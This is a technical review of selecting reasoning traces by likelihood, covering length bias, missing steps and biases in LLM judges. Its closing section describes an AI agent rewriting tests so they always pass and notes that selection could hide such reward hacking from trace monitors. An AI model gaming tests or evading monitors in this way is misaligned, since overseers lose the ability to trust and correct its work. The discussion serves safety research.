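The weight rises quickly through the lower ranks and is the same for all traces in the top quarter, so one highly probable trace can't dominate the vote. The same curve applies to every question. Compared with a plain vote, rank weighting (last column of the table above) raised the score in five settings, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three, with changes between −1.0 and +1.5 points.

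The large losses disappear mainly because likelihood now has little influence. After the rescaling and the limits that Yang and colleagues impose, eight traces with different sums get weights between 0.75 and about 1.15. The most probable trace counts only about one and a half times as much as the least probable. That difference can settle a close vote but rarely overturns a clear majority.

Using ranks also does nothing to remove length bias from the order. If shorter traces have higher sums, they still rank higher.

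### Exponents that adapt to the question

Xiao and colleagues keep the likelihoods but choose a different exponent for each question. They prove that if P is the probability of drawing a correct trace at exponent α, then

dP/dα = P × (1 − P) × δ

where δ is the mean S of correct traces minus the mean S of incorrect ones, both under the current power distribution. Sharpening helps while δ is positive and hurts while it is negative. Suppose half the traces are correct and δ is −10. Raising α by 0.01 then lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points. Length alone could produce that gap, for example if correct traces are 100 tokens longer and every token averages −0.1.

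δ is unknown for a new question, so the method uses agreement between answers instead. It first draws four power samples at α = 4 and checks whether traces whose answers agree with the others also have higher sums. It raises the exponent if they do and lowers it if they have lower sums. It repeats this within a budget of 12 traces, then takes a majority vote among those drawn at the final exponent. If a model often repeats the same wrong answer, the method can move the exponent in the wrong direction.

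On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the adaptive method scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at a fixed exponent of 4. But the adaptive method could vote over several traces, while the fixed-exponent figure is for a single trace, so the comparison does not show how much changing the exponent contributed. A fairer baseline would be a vote over 12 traces at the fixed exponent.

In a separate test of exponents 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 MATH500 questions, Xiao and colleagues found more direct evidence that the best exponent varies by question. Average accuracy was 17 points lower with an exponent of 4 for every question than with each question's best exponent, and 13 points lower with an exponent of 2. These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers picked each question's best exponent from the same noisy results they used to measure the gaps.

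In the main experiments, the exponent could range from 1 to 8. Lowering it to 1 removes the extra penalty on long traces, but the method cannot favor longer traces, even on questions where they are more often correct.

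## Whether likelihood scores notice missing reasoning

A translation that is too short has left out part of its source, but a reasoning trace can be short either because it is concise or because it skips a necessary step. Favoring short traces would do less harm if skipping a necessary step always lowered the summed log-likelihood S, but it can raise S.

Suppose a correct trace has 300 tokens with an average log-likelihood of −0.3, so the summed log-likelihood S is −90. Deleting a necessary 30-token step with the same average raises S by 9. The deletion also makes the later tokens harder to predict, which might lower S by 6. S then rises to −87, while the average falls from −0.300 to −0.322. S falls only if the later tokens lose more log-likelihood than removing the step adds.

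### Scoring damaged traces

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether likelihood-based scores depend on the connections between steps. They drew ten traces per question from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The five benchmarks included LogiQA and AR-LSAT, two multiple-choice tests of logic. They kept the trace with the best self-certainty, average log-likelihood or entropy. Then they repeated the selection after changing how the traces were scored, while each trace kept its original answer. A step was roughly a sentence. The changes were:

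- Isolated steps. The scoring model reads the question and a single step, with attention to all other steps blocked. In a harsher version it doesn't see the question either.
- A much smaller scoring model. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which struggles to follow multi-step arguments, computes the scores.
- Paraphrase. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each step separately and keeps its meaning.
- Shuffling. The steps appear in random order.
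- Truncation. The scoring model reads only the beginning of each trace.

The experiments do not test S, because all three scores are averages over tokens. Kim and Kim report an average loss of less than one percentage point and conclude that the scores mostly measure how natural each sentence is by itself.

The table gives selection accuracy averaged over the five benchmarks. The log-likelihood rows come from the paper's appendix, which covers only two of the changes for that score.

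| Score and model | Intact | Isolated steps | Question hidden too | Small scorer | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty, Qwen | 51.8 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 46.7 | 50.1 |
| Self-certainty, Llama | 32.0 | 29.7 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 30.1 |
| Self-certainty, Phi | 32.3 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 30.7 | 34.6 |
| Log-likelihood, Qwen | 45.8 | – | – | 48.1 | 45.6 |
| Log-likelihood, Llama | 24.5 | – | – | 29.3 | 26.5 |
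| Log-likelihood, Phi | 30.8 | – | – | 32.5 | 31.9 |

Kim and Kim tested paraphrasing only with Qwen on MATH-500. It lowered the accuracy of self-certainty and log-likelihood by 0.2 points each, or one question in 500, and did not change the accuracy of entropy. This is weak evidence about missing reasoning, because a faithful paraphrase keeps every claim.

### Where accuracy fell

The paper's text does not match its tables. According to the text, isolating the steps slightly raised Qwen's accuracy and lowered Phi's by almost 7 points. In the table, Qwen and Llama lost accuracy and Phi's hardly changed. The text also describes the main figures as averages of the three scores, but they equal the appendix figures for self-certainty alone. For self-certainty, the average loss across the three models was below one point only for shuffling. It was 1.5 points for isolated steps, 2.1 when the question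 was also hidden, and 3.5 for the small scorer.

Even these averages understate the effect, because several benchmarks left little room for a loss. Qwen was already right on 95.6% of MATH-500 questions, so most of its ten traces per question were probably correct and almost any choice would do. At the other end, Phi scored 21.7% on GPQA-Diamond and 20.9% on AR-LSAT, where guessing gives 25% and 20%. Phi's improvement under shuffling comes entirely from those two tests. Where accuracy was well above guessing and well below 100%, the losses were often larger:

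| Self-certainty | Intact | Isolated steps | Question hidden too | Small scorer | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 52.0 | 45.5 | 42.9 | 32.8 | 44.4 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 46.2 | 39.4 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 41.4 |
| Phi, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 48.8 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The appendix gives 45% instead of 32.8% for Qwen with the small scorer. The main tables give Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K as 36%, which is implausibly low for that model. A later table has the three models averaging about 90%. The main tables also omit the accuracy of a random pick, so a loss of two points could be a small part of what the score contributes or all of it.

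Average log-likelihood, by contrast, selected more accurately for all three models when the small scorer computed it, and shuffling the steps either changed accuracy little or improved it. On MATH-500, Llama's accuracy rose from 21.0% to 33.6% with the small scorer and to 29.2% with shuffled steps. But 21.0% is less than half of what self-certainty achieved on the same traces, so the unmodified score was already a poor selector. One possible reason is that Kim and Kim let the model write up to its full context length, and a trace that repeats itself for thousands of tokens has a very high average log-likelihood.

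### What truncation did

Kim and Kim ran the truncation test only with Qwen on MATH-500, where traces averaged about 22,000 characters. Selection by self-certainty worked about equally well at cutoffs from 1,000 to 30,000 characters, and a cutoff of 5,000 to 10,000 was enough for competitive accuracy. Average log-likelihood and entropy were slightly more sensitive to the cutoff, and their accuracy declined as the scoring model processed more of each trace.

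The paper states the cutoff in characters in one place and in tokens in another. A cutoff of 10,000 characters would remove more than half of an average trace, but a cutoff of 10,000 tokens would leave most traces whole, because an average trace is shorter than that. Characters seem more likely, because the paper compares the cutoffs with a length in characters.

Truncation also removes differences in length. Traces of 15,000 and 40,000 characters both become 10,000 characters long, so predictable text near the end of the longer one can no longer raise its average. This could explain why selecting by log-likelihood worked better when it used only the beginnings of traces. But Qwen's high accuracy on this benchmark limits what the test can show. On other models and harder problems, Fu and colleagues found that confidence near the end of a trace, or where confidence was lowest, separated right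 from wrong traces better than average confidence over the whole trace.

All of these experiments are also limited because they damage every candidate in the same way. If shuffling lowered all ten scores by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same even if the drop was large. A researcher could test whether a score detects a missing step by putting an intact trace and a copy without that step in the same pool and counting how often the copy ranks higher.

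### A contrastive score

Kim and Kim propose a score that gives less credit for fluency:

contrastive score = R − α × R̂

R is an ordinary average score, such as self-certainty. R̂ is the same score computed on isolated steps, in the main version with the question hidden as well. The constant α is usually 0.5. The subtraction favors text that is predictable because of what came before it over text that would be predictable anywhere. The following invented example uses average log-likelihood for R:

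| Sentence | R, in context | R̂, in isolation | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock phrase | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| A deduction from earlier steps | −0.30 | −2.50 | 0.95 |
| The same deduction, repeated word for word | −0.02 | −2.50 | 1.23 |

The contrastive score can still reward padding. It scores the deduction above the stock phrase, as intended, but it scores the repetition highest, because a copied sentence is easy to predict only when the original is in the context.

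The results are also unconvincing. The text reports an overall accuracy of 39.1% for the contrastive score and 38.7% for self-certainty, but in the table that compares them, self-certainty is ahead on all five benchmarks when the traces are intact, by up to 1.3 points. In that table, shuffling and the small scorer reduce the contrastive score's average accuracy less than self-certainty's, although Kim and Kim designed the contrastive score to be more sensitive to such damage. With log-likelihood as the base, the appendix figures imply that accuracy rises from 33.7% to 34.5%. Raising α to 1, which subtracts the isolated score in full, lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 49.2% for Qwen and from 32.0% to 28.5% for Phi.

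In translation, a similar comparison can locate omissions. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, delete a phrase from the source sentence and recompute the translation's average log-likelihood. If deleting "after landing" makes the translation more probable, for example, the translation probably omits that phrase. On Chinese–English output, the method flagged 62% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as containing omissions, but only 26% of its flags were correct. For English–German, the figures were 19% and 22%.

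For reasoning traces, this method would have the same limit as any coverage check against the question: it could miss skipped intermediate steps.

### How accuracy changes with length

A score that misses gaps in reasoning does little harm if shorter traces are just as good. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, found that accuracy first rises and then falls as traces get longer. They generated 60 solutions of widely varying length for each problem in a set of hard competition problems and recorded which number of steps gave the highest accuracy. For Qwen2.5 models, the best number fell from 14 steps at 1.5 billion parameters to 4 at 72 billion. For the smallest model, it rose with question difficulty (correlation 0.57). These optima are rough because there were few solutions of each length.

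They attribute the curve to two kinds of error: each step has to do too much when there are few, and small errors accumulate when there are many. In one experiment, a small model added up 25 numbers in a varying number of steps. It was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. If steps fail independently, 68% over 24 steps means each step succeeds 98.4% of the time.

S has no such optimum, so selecting by it can help when most of a model's traces are longer than the best length and hurt when most are shorter.

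Within a question, the best traces are usually among the shorter ones. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) ranked ten samples per question by length for two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models. Accuracy was highest for the second-shortest sample in two of the four combinations of model and benchmark, the shortest in one and the fourth-shortest in one. *ShorterBetter* (2025) found that wrong attempts were on average 5,500 to 5,900 tokens longer than right attempts at the same problems.

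Length matters mainly on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy on these questions peaked near the average length of the correct traces or slightly below it, and was lower for shorter and longer traces. Accuracy hardly changed with length on questions that were easy or too hard for the model. Selection matters most on the questions where accuracy varies with length, so always taking the shortest trace would favor short traces too strongly.

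The relation between trace length and accuracy also differs between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted MATH-500 traces into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 84.4% in its longest group, only a few points below its peak. Harder problems get longer traces, so part of DeepSeek-R1's decline is due to difficulty rather than length.

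### Longer traces and the most common answer

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models by reinforcement learning with different length penalties. In many settings, single-sample accuracy peaked at an intermediate average length. On AIME 2024, a version of Qwen3-4B-Base that averaged about 6,600 tokens scored 24.7%, while the version without a penalty averaged over 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%.

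The most common answer, however, kept getting more accurate as traces grew longer. Nohara and colleagues call the share of problems on which the most common answer is right "mode accuracy". (The mode here is an answer, not the most probable trace.) They call the average share of samples that give some other answer "mode leakage", and it rose among the longest traces. An invented example shows how both can happen:

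| | Most common answer is right | Samples that agree with it | Single-sample accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter traces | 60% of problems | 90% | 54% |
| Longer traces | 80% of problems | 60% | 48% |

The last column excludes correct samples outside the most common group. A majority vote would gain 20 points from the longer traces, while a single random trace would lose 6. This favors voting over picking one trace when traces are long. But the study compares differently trained versions of a model, so it does not show that the longer samples from a single model give a better majority vote.

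Short traces are less reliable when a prompt forces them to be short. In *From Long to Short*, Han, Zhan and colleagues (2025) limited the number of steps that Llama-3.1-8B could use on MATH-500 problems and drew 16 samples per problem. Among the answers in which the model was most confident, right and wrong ones had clearly different lengths under a loose limit. Under a tight limit, their lengths overlapped heavily, and wrong answers came to dominate the shortest outputs.

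This result does not apply directly to best-of-N, because best-of-N chooses among traces that the model wrote freely. It is more relevant to training that rewards a high S, which could push the model toward writing shorter traces.

### Redundant words, missing checks and missing steps

A short trace may omit redundant words, a check that would have caught an error, or a step the reader needs. The likelihood score S does not distinguish between these cases.

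The evidence on redundant words is good. *ChainPrune* (2026) trained models to write more concise traces, which reduced redundant steps by 66% and unproductive reflections by 62% while accuracy stayed the same or improved. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared how well a model answered questions with different versions of its traces. Accuracy was 98.95% with the full traces, 93.70% after the removal of reflections that seemed redundant, and 73.60% with traces cut to the same length regardless of content. Accuracy can therefore depend far more on which parts of a trace are removed than on the trace's length.

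Checks are often redundant too. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first answering a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reflections used 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Hassid and colleagues also found that correct traces backtracked less often than incorrect ones, and that this held in almost all cases even among traces of similar length.

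But S also penalizes the rare check that catches a mistake, so a trace that makes a mistake and stops can outrank one that goes on to correct it. The gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points suggests how much accuracy depends on such corrections overall, but not how many of them would be lost if S were used to select traces.

Training experiments separate checks from derivations more clearly. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, fine-tuned two small models on traces with different parts removed:

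| Training traces | R1-distilled Llama 8B | R1-distilled Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.7 | 57.0 |
| Without checks | 62.9 | 63.0 |
| Without derivation steps | 38.1 | 41.5 |

They also tried removing only the steps whose removal least changed the perplexity of the surrounding text. Removing derivation steps this way still lowered the Llama model's score by 3 to 4 points. For the Qwen model, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2. Perplexity therefore did not reliably identify which steps the models could do without. These results concern what a model learns from traces and may not apply to choosing among finished ones.

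A model can skip a step that a reader needs and still answer correctly, so accuracy can't show whether a trace has such gaps. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes them in training data written by human experts, who leave out steps that seem trivial to them. Strong models may do the same. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the 72-billion-parameter model did best with four steps, which a less capable reader might struggle to follow. But long traces also burden readers, so *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures both conciseness and whether a weaker model can successfully continue a partial trace.

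A language model that reads the trace can detect missing steps. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade traces for coverage, meaning whether a trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Intact traces scored close to 100%, and scores fell when the researchers deleted random paragraphs or an important step. On correct answers to hard questions, average coverage ranged from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some traces by gpt-oss-120b, the final solution was "never mentioned or supported by the reasoning".

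None of these studies measures coverage in traces selected by likelihood. Selecting by S could favor traces with gaps, including those that omit what influenced the answer, without reducing accuracy. A researcher could test this by grading the coverage of several correct traces for each question and checking whether the traces with the highest S have lower coverage.

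## Graders and judges that use likelihood or prefer a length

A language model that reads a trace can detect a missing step, so it could be used to check traces chosen by likelihood. This check is of little use if the model's own verdicts depend on length or likelihood. Automatic graders could go wrong in different ways. Many benchmarks rank fixed answer options by log-probability, some quality metrics use a text's likelihood as its grade, and judge models write a verdict.

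### Ranking fixed answer options

In one common kind of multiple-choice test, the software appends each option to the question, computes the option's summed log-likelihood S, and counts the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that this may often select the shortest option.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that avoids length bias. The prompt lists the options with letters, and the software scores only the letters, which are equally long. But small models gave a more informative signal when the software scored the full text of each option, so length still matters in early training, when developers compare small models to choose their data.

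The usual correction is to divide S by the option's length. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, which documents a widely used evaluation program, describes dividing by the length in bytes instead of tokens, so two models that assign the same probability to a sentence but split it into different numbers of tokens get the same score.

Another correction, pointwise mutual information, subtracts the option's log-probability without the question:

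score = log p(option | question) − log p(option)

Both terms add up the same tokens, so much of the length penalty cancels. The score rewards options that the question makes more probable.

Dividing log-likelihood by length often over-corrects and favors long options, as Oostermeijer (2026) shows in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*. One possible cause is that the first token is hard to predict, which also favors long steps in reasoning traces. Suppose a typical option of T tokens has a total log-likelihood of S = −2 − T, where each token contributes −1 and the first contributes an extra −2. The average per token is then −1 − 2/T, which rises with length.

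Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, computes the probability of each option under an explicit prior over answer length. A simple, invented prior illustrates the principle. If π(T) is the prior weight given to length T, Bayes' rule gives

p(option i | question, prior) = e^(Sᵢ) π(Tᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Sⱼ) π(Tⱼ)

If each extra token typically lowers S by 1, a prior proportional to e^T over the range of option lengths cancels this penalty. The ranking then depends on S + T, which has the same form as a machine translation score with a word reward.

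| Option | Tokens | Sum S | Average S / T | S + T | Probability with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | **−3** | −3.00 | −2 | 21% |
| B | 4 | −5 | −1.25 | **−1** | **58%** |
| C | 10 | −12 | **−1.20** | −2 | 21% |

The sum picks the shortest option and the average picks the longest. The prior favors B because B is more probable than a typical four-token option, while A and C are exactly as probable as their lengths suggest.

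Oostermeijer found less length bias with Bayesian accuracy than with the sum or the average, across benchmarks and different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. Bayesian accuracy needs no extra model runs. Removing a linear effect of length can still leave other biases, such as a preference for common phrases.

Other work finds that length normalization is unreliable. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports that models treat labels of different lengths inconsistently even after normalization. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* finds that both ordinary and length-normalized scores respond to superficial features of the options.

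For models that answer questions about images, *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that dividing scores by a power of length helped when the correct option was shorter and hurt when it was longer. Average gains were small or negative. The direction is odd because, with a positive exponent, dividing the summed score can only move the choice to a longer option. Either the baseline was not the plain sum or the exponent was negative.

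Evaluation choices can affect which model looks best. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, trained on different text collections, with two evaluation setups. The resulting rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6. The setups differed in five respects, including length normalization, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of normalization.

A length prior that works for answer options may not work for reasoning traces. Benchmark authors write the options, which are usually short, contain no reasoning, and are the same for every model. Traces are sampled from the model itself and can differ in length by thousands of tokens, so a small error in the prior can have a large effect. For example, if the reward per token is too high by 0.01, a trace with 5,000 extra tokens gains 50 in log-probability.

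### Likelihood as a grade for quality

Before judges that write verdicts became common, researchers often graded generated text by its probability under a language model. BARTScore and GPTScore, for example, score a text using the log-probabilities of its tokens given a source document or an instruction. Researchers reasoned that a model trained on good text should assign high probability to good text.

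In tests on summaries, *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found that most versions of both metrics gave higher scores to longer summaries when they had no human reference summary. With a reference, the pattern was similar but weaker. Versions fine-tuned on XSUM, a collection of very short news summaries, were the exception. A model's training can therefore change the direction of the bias. The correlations do not measure how much of the preference was unjustified, because a longer summary may cover more of the source.

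*ContrastScore* (2025) tries to reduce length bias and likelihood bias, the tendency to overrate probable text, by contrasting the probabilities from a larger and a smaller model. With two Qwen models, its length-bias score for summaries was 0.253, lower than the baseline's 0.349. With two Llama models, it reduced likelihood bias by 37% for summaries and 61% for translations compared with the larger model alone.

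Using such a metric to check a likelihood-based choice would be close to circular. If the metric is the average log-likelihood under the model that wrote the traces, the trace selected by that average will always score highest. Likelihood under a different model can rank the traces differently, but both models may assign high probability to the same stock phrases and repetitions.

### Why judges preferred longer answers

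A judge reads one or more answers and writes a grade or names a winner, so it does not add up the answers' log-probabilities. Length can still affect its verdict, and early studies repeatedly found that judges favored longer answers.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges mostly reward the additional information in longer answers. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which they measure by entropy. Their judge, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, compared each answer with an ordinary GPT-4 answer to the same instruction.

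The experiments varied the two parts separately. Asking for detailed answers raised the win rate above 50%, and asking for concise ones lowered it. But repeating an answer three times added length without information, and the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also did much worse than ordinary ones.

This is good evidence that the judge did not simply choose the longer text. However, an answer pasted three times looks broken, and the penalty for that could have hidden a smaller preference for length. The judge could also overvalue information the user did not need. In one example about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a long answer, while people preferred a concise one.

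If information mass behaves like ordinary entropy, such a judge favors traces that S ranks low, because more informative text is harder to predict and usually longer, and both lower its summed log-likelihood. The judge might therefore catch some of the overly short traces that S selects, but it might also reject concise traces that are complete.

### Different judges, different directions

Later results do not support a general rule that judges prefer long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers, one an expanded version of the other and about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge was expected to call each pair a tie. Length bias is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

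| Judge | Length bias | Bias towards formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama and Gemini Pro clearly prefer longer answers. Claude's preference for shorter ones is a net difference of only six pairs, which could be chance. The last column gives the preference for text with headings and lists over plain prose with the same content. For four of the five judges, this preference was stronger than the effect of length, so a study that compares long, formatted answers with short, plain ones could mistake one bias for the other.

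Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated copy. Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of the pairs. This suggests that Claude's mild preference for brevity did not extend to incomplete answers. The test provides little information about Llama and Gemini, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100%.

Some automatic graders of translations are biased against long ones. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied metrics that estimate quality without a reference translation, including judges based on language models. Across ten language pairs, the metrics counted more errors as translations grew longer, even in translations with no errors. Developers also use such metrics to choose among candidate translations, so this bias could bring back the preference for short output that they removed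 from the likelihood score.

### Long steps that a judge marks as wrong

The most detailed evidence on reasoning traces also points to a bias against length. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) had GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 steps from mathematical solutions that people had already labeled. The judge accepted 83.1% of the steps, while the human labelers accepted 91.3%. For steps longer than 200 characters, the judge's acceptance rate was about 30 percentage points below the human rate.

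Long steps tend to be complex and to come late in a trace, so the figure does not isolate the effect of length. In the first fifth of a trace, the judge's acceptance rate was 2.7 points higher than people's. In the last fifth, the judge accepted 59.9% of steps, while people accepted 92.1%. The judge was also especially strict with calculations and checks. Comparing long and short steps of the same type at the same position would show how much of the gap is due to length.

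Whether this strictness penalizes long traces depends on how the software combines the step grades. If it averages them, short and long traces lose about the same amount when the judge is strict only in the last fifth of every trace, but long traces lose more when strictness grows with the number of preceding steps. If the software accepts a trace only when every step passes, even a constant error rate favors short traces, because each added step lowers the chance of acceptance, just as each added token lowers summed log-likelihood. A judge that independently rejects 5% of sound steps accepts a sound 10-step trace 60% of the time and a sound 40-step trace only 13% of the time.

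Telling the judge about its pattern of errors reduced the overall gap from 7.8 to 0.9 points on a separate set of 1,000 steps. But on a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3% (guessing gives 50%). The judge became less strict but not much better at finding mistakes, so a judge can lose most of its apparent bias and still be a poor check on a selected trace.

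Comparing whole traces in pairs might reduce such errors. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a large Qwen3 model compare two traces for the same problem, with the reference answer available. They randomly swapped the order of the traces and added 12,886 pairs in which a smaller model was right and a larger one wrong, partly to keep longer reasoning from becoming a shortcut to the label. The Qwen3 model judged each pair eight times, and the researchers kept a label only if at least five verdicts agreed.

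Randomizing the order of the traces keeps the judge's preference for the first one from favoring one kind of trace, and repeated voting filters out unstable verdicts. Voting cannot remove a consistent preference for length, because all eight verdicts come from the same model. The judge's instructions also listed efficiency as a criterion, which could justify preferring the shorter of two sound traces.

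### Judges and text they can predict

Judges also tend to favor text to which they assign high probability. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared ratings by eight language models with human ratings. The models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. The paper proposes that judges favor their own answers because those answers have low perplexity for them.

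Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar pattern among related models. They took a larger and a smaller model from each of four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and collected 9,312 pairwise verdicts, with every family judging every pairing. No judge graded its own output. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges.

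Answers from the judge's own model family averaged a log-likelihood of −0.69 per token under the judge, compared with −1.38 for other answers, which makes each token about twice as probable on average. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to a statistical model that accounted for length and estimated quality, the effect of shared family shrank by 61%. They treat the reduction as descriptive, not as proof that likelihood causes the preference. The judge might respond to some feature of the writing that also makes it predictable. They measured likelihood on only the first 400 characters of each answer, so the result doesn't cover predictable text near the end of a long trace.

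Two other studies show that likelihood explains at most part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a judge compare answers in English and Chinese. The judge's preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so this difference accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. When the perplexity difference was the same, the language of the answers still affected the verdict.

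*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted answers into four groups by their perplexity under the judge. If judges favored their own answers only because those answers were more familiar, meaning lower in perplexity, the preference should have disappeared among equally familiar answers. In the group with the lowest perplexity, the measure of self-preference, where 1 means none, was still 1.48 on a programming benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one. However, each group covered a quarter of all answers, so a judge's own answers may still have been the most predictable within it. On both benchmarks, self-preference grew with answer length, perhaps because longer answers are harder to evaluate.

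### Whether a judge can check the choice independently

Suppose a model writes 32 traces, the software keeps the one with the highest average log-likelihood, and a judge from the same model family approves it. The approval may add little evidence that the trace is correct, because the trace was selected for being predictable to a closely related model, and that predictability could also have made the judge more likely to approve it.

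Suppose the trace selected by likelihood is wrong on 40 of 100 questions. In tests, the judge approved 20% of randomly chosen wrong traces, so a developer expects it to approve 8 of the 40. But selection by likelihood picked the most fluent wrong traces, and the judge approves half of those, so 20 errors pass. The tests underestimated the judge's error rate on selected traces because they used random ones.

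None of these studies had judges grade reasoning traces selected by likelihood, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. The familiarity results come mostly from ordinary answers, where a judge may have little besides style to go on. A judge that works through a mathematical argument could rely less on fluency, although GPT-5-mini's weak detection of unsound steps is a reason to doubt this.

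The overlap should also depend on the selection score. Judges' preference for familiar text concerns probability per token, so it overlaps most directly with the average log-likelihood. Length matters more with the summed log-likelihood. A judge that grades long steps strictly could share the sum's bias toward short traces, while one that rewards extra detail could oppose it. Opposing biases don't make the pair reliable, because the selector may favor shorter traces and the judge longer ones on every question.

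### Controls that would reveal a shared error

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter answer is better. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of +20 percentage points. The calculation requires pairs of both kinds, and the two sets should be equally difficult.

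*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs correct long reasoning traces with incorrect short ones, and the reverse. It also pairs a bare correct answer with a long, incorrect argument. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses three answers to each arithmetic problem: a concise correct one, a verbose correct one and an incorrect one. Comparing the two correct answers measures the effect of length with correctness held fixed. Comparing them with the incorrect answer shows whether that effect is large enough to make a wrong answer rank above a correct one.

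Comparing answers of similar length removes most of the difference in length between them. Hu and colleagues built a benchmark, AdapAlpaca, that compares each answer with a reference in the same length range. Preference training raised the win rates of several models on both this benchmark and the original, but by more on the original, where length could contribute. Matching reasoning traces by length leaves out the questions on which right and wrong traces always differ in length, and those may be the questions where selection goes wrong.

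Using a judge from a different model family helps only if the comparison separates the judge's preference from the quality of the traces. Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family's answers and found that Qwen and Yi were equally biased toward their own families, at +0.076. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families made Qwen seem strongly biased, at +0.160, and Yi unbiased, at −0.004, because Qwen's answers were better on average and Yi's worse.

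The same design would work for selected traces, with judges from several model families grading the likelihood-selected trace and a random trace of similar length for each question. If both traces are wrong and the judge related to the model that wrote them favors the selected trace more than the other judges do, predictability has probably influenced its grades. Agreement among the families would be weaker evidence of independence, because models trained on similar text may give high grades to the same wrong argument.

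On problems with a known answer, exact matching can show how often the judge approves wrong traces. Althoubi notes that length can still affect the result if the matching software fails to read answers more often in long traces, because it counts unreadable answers as wrong. A test should therefore report unreadable answers separately.

A matching answer does not prove that the reasoning is sound, so this control measures only one kind of error. Human labels for single steps, like those that showed GPT-5-mini to be strict, can measure the rest. They are expensive, but a test of shared error needs them only for pairs where both traces reach the right answer and the judge prefers the one with the higher likelihood.

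## What likelihood-based selection could do to the monitoring of reasoning

Developers monitor reasoning traces to catch misconduct as well as mistakes, usually with another language model as the monitor. An AI agent told to repair a program might rewrite the tests so that they always pass, and this plan may appear in its trace even when the finished code looks normal. Exploiting a flaw in an objective like this is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost every setting tested, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs.

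If a system draws 32 traces and keeps one, the monitor may see only that one. A score that favors short traces could then select one that omits a sentence that would reveal misbehavior. No published study appears to have measured monitorability in traces selected by likelihood, so any claim about this risk is an inference from related experiments, mostly on reasoning effort and on training models to write less.

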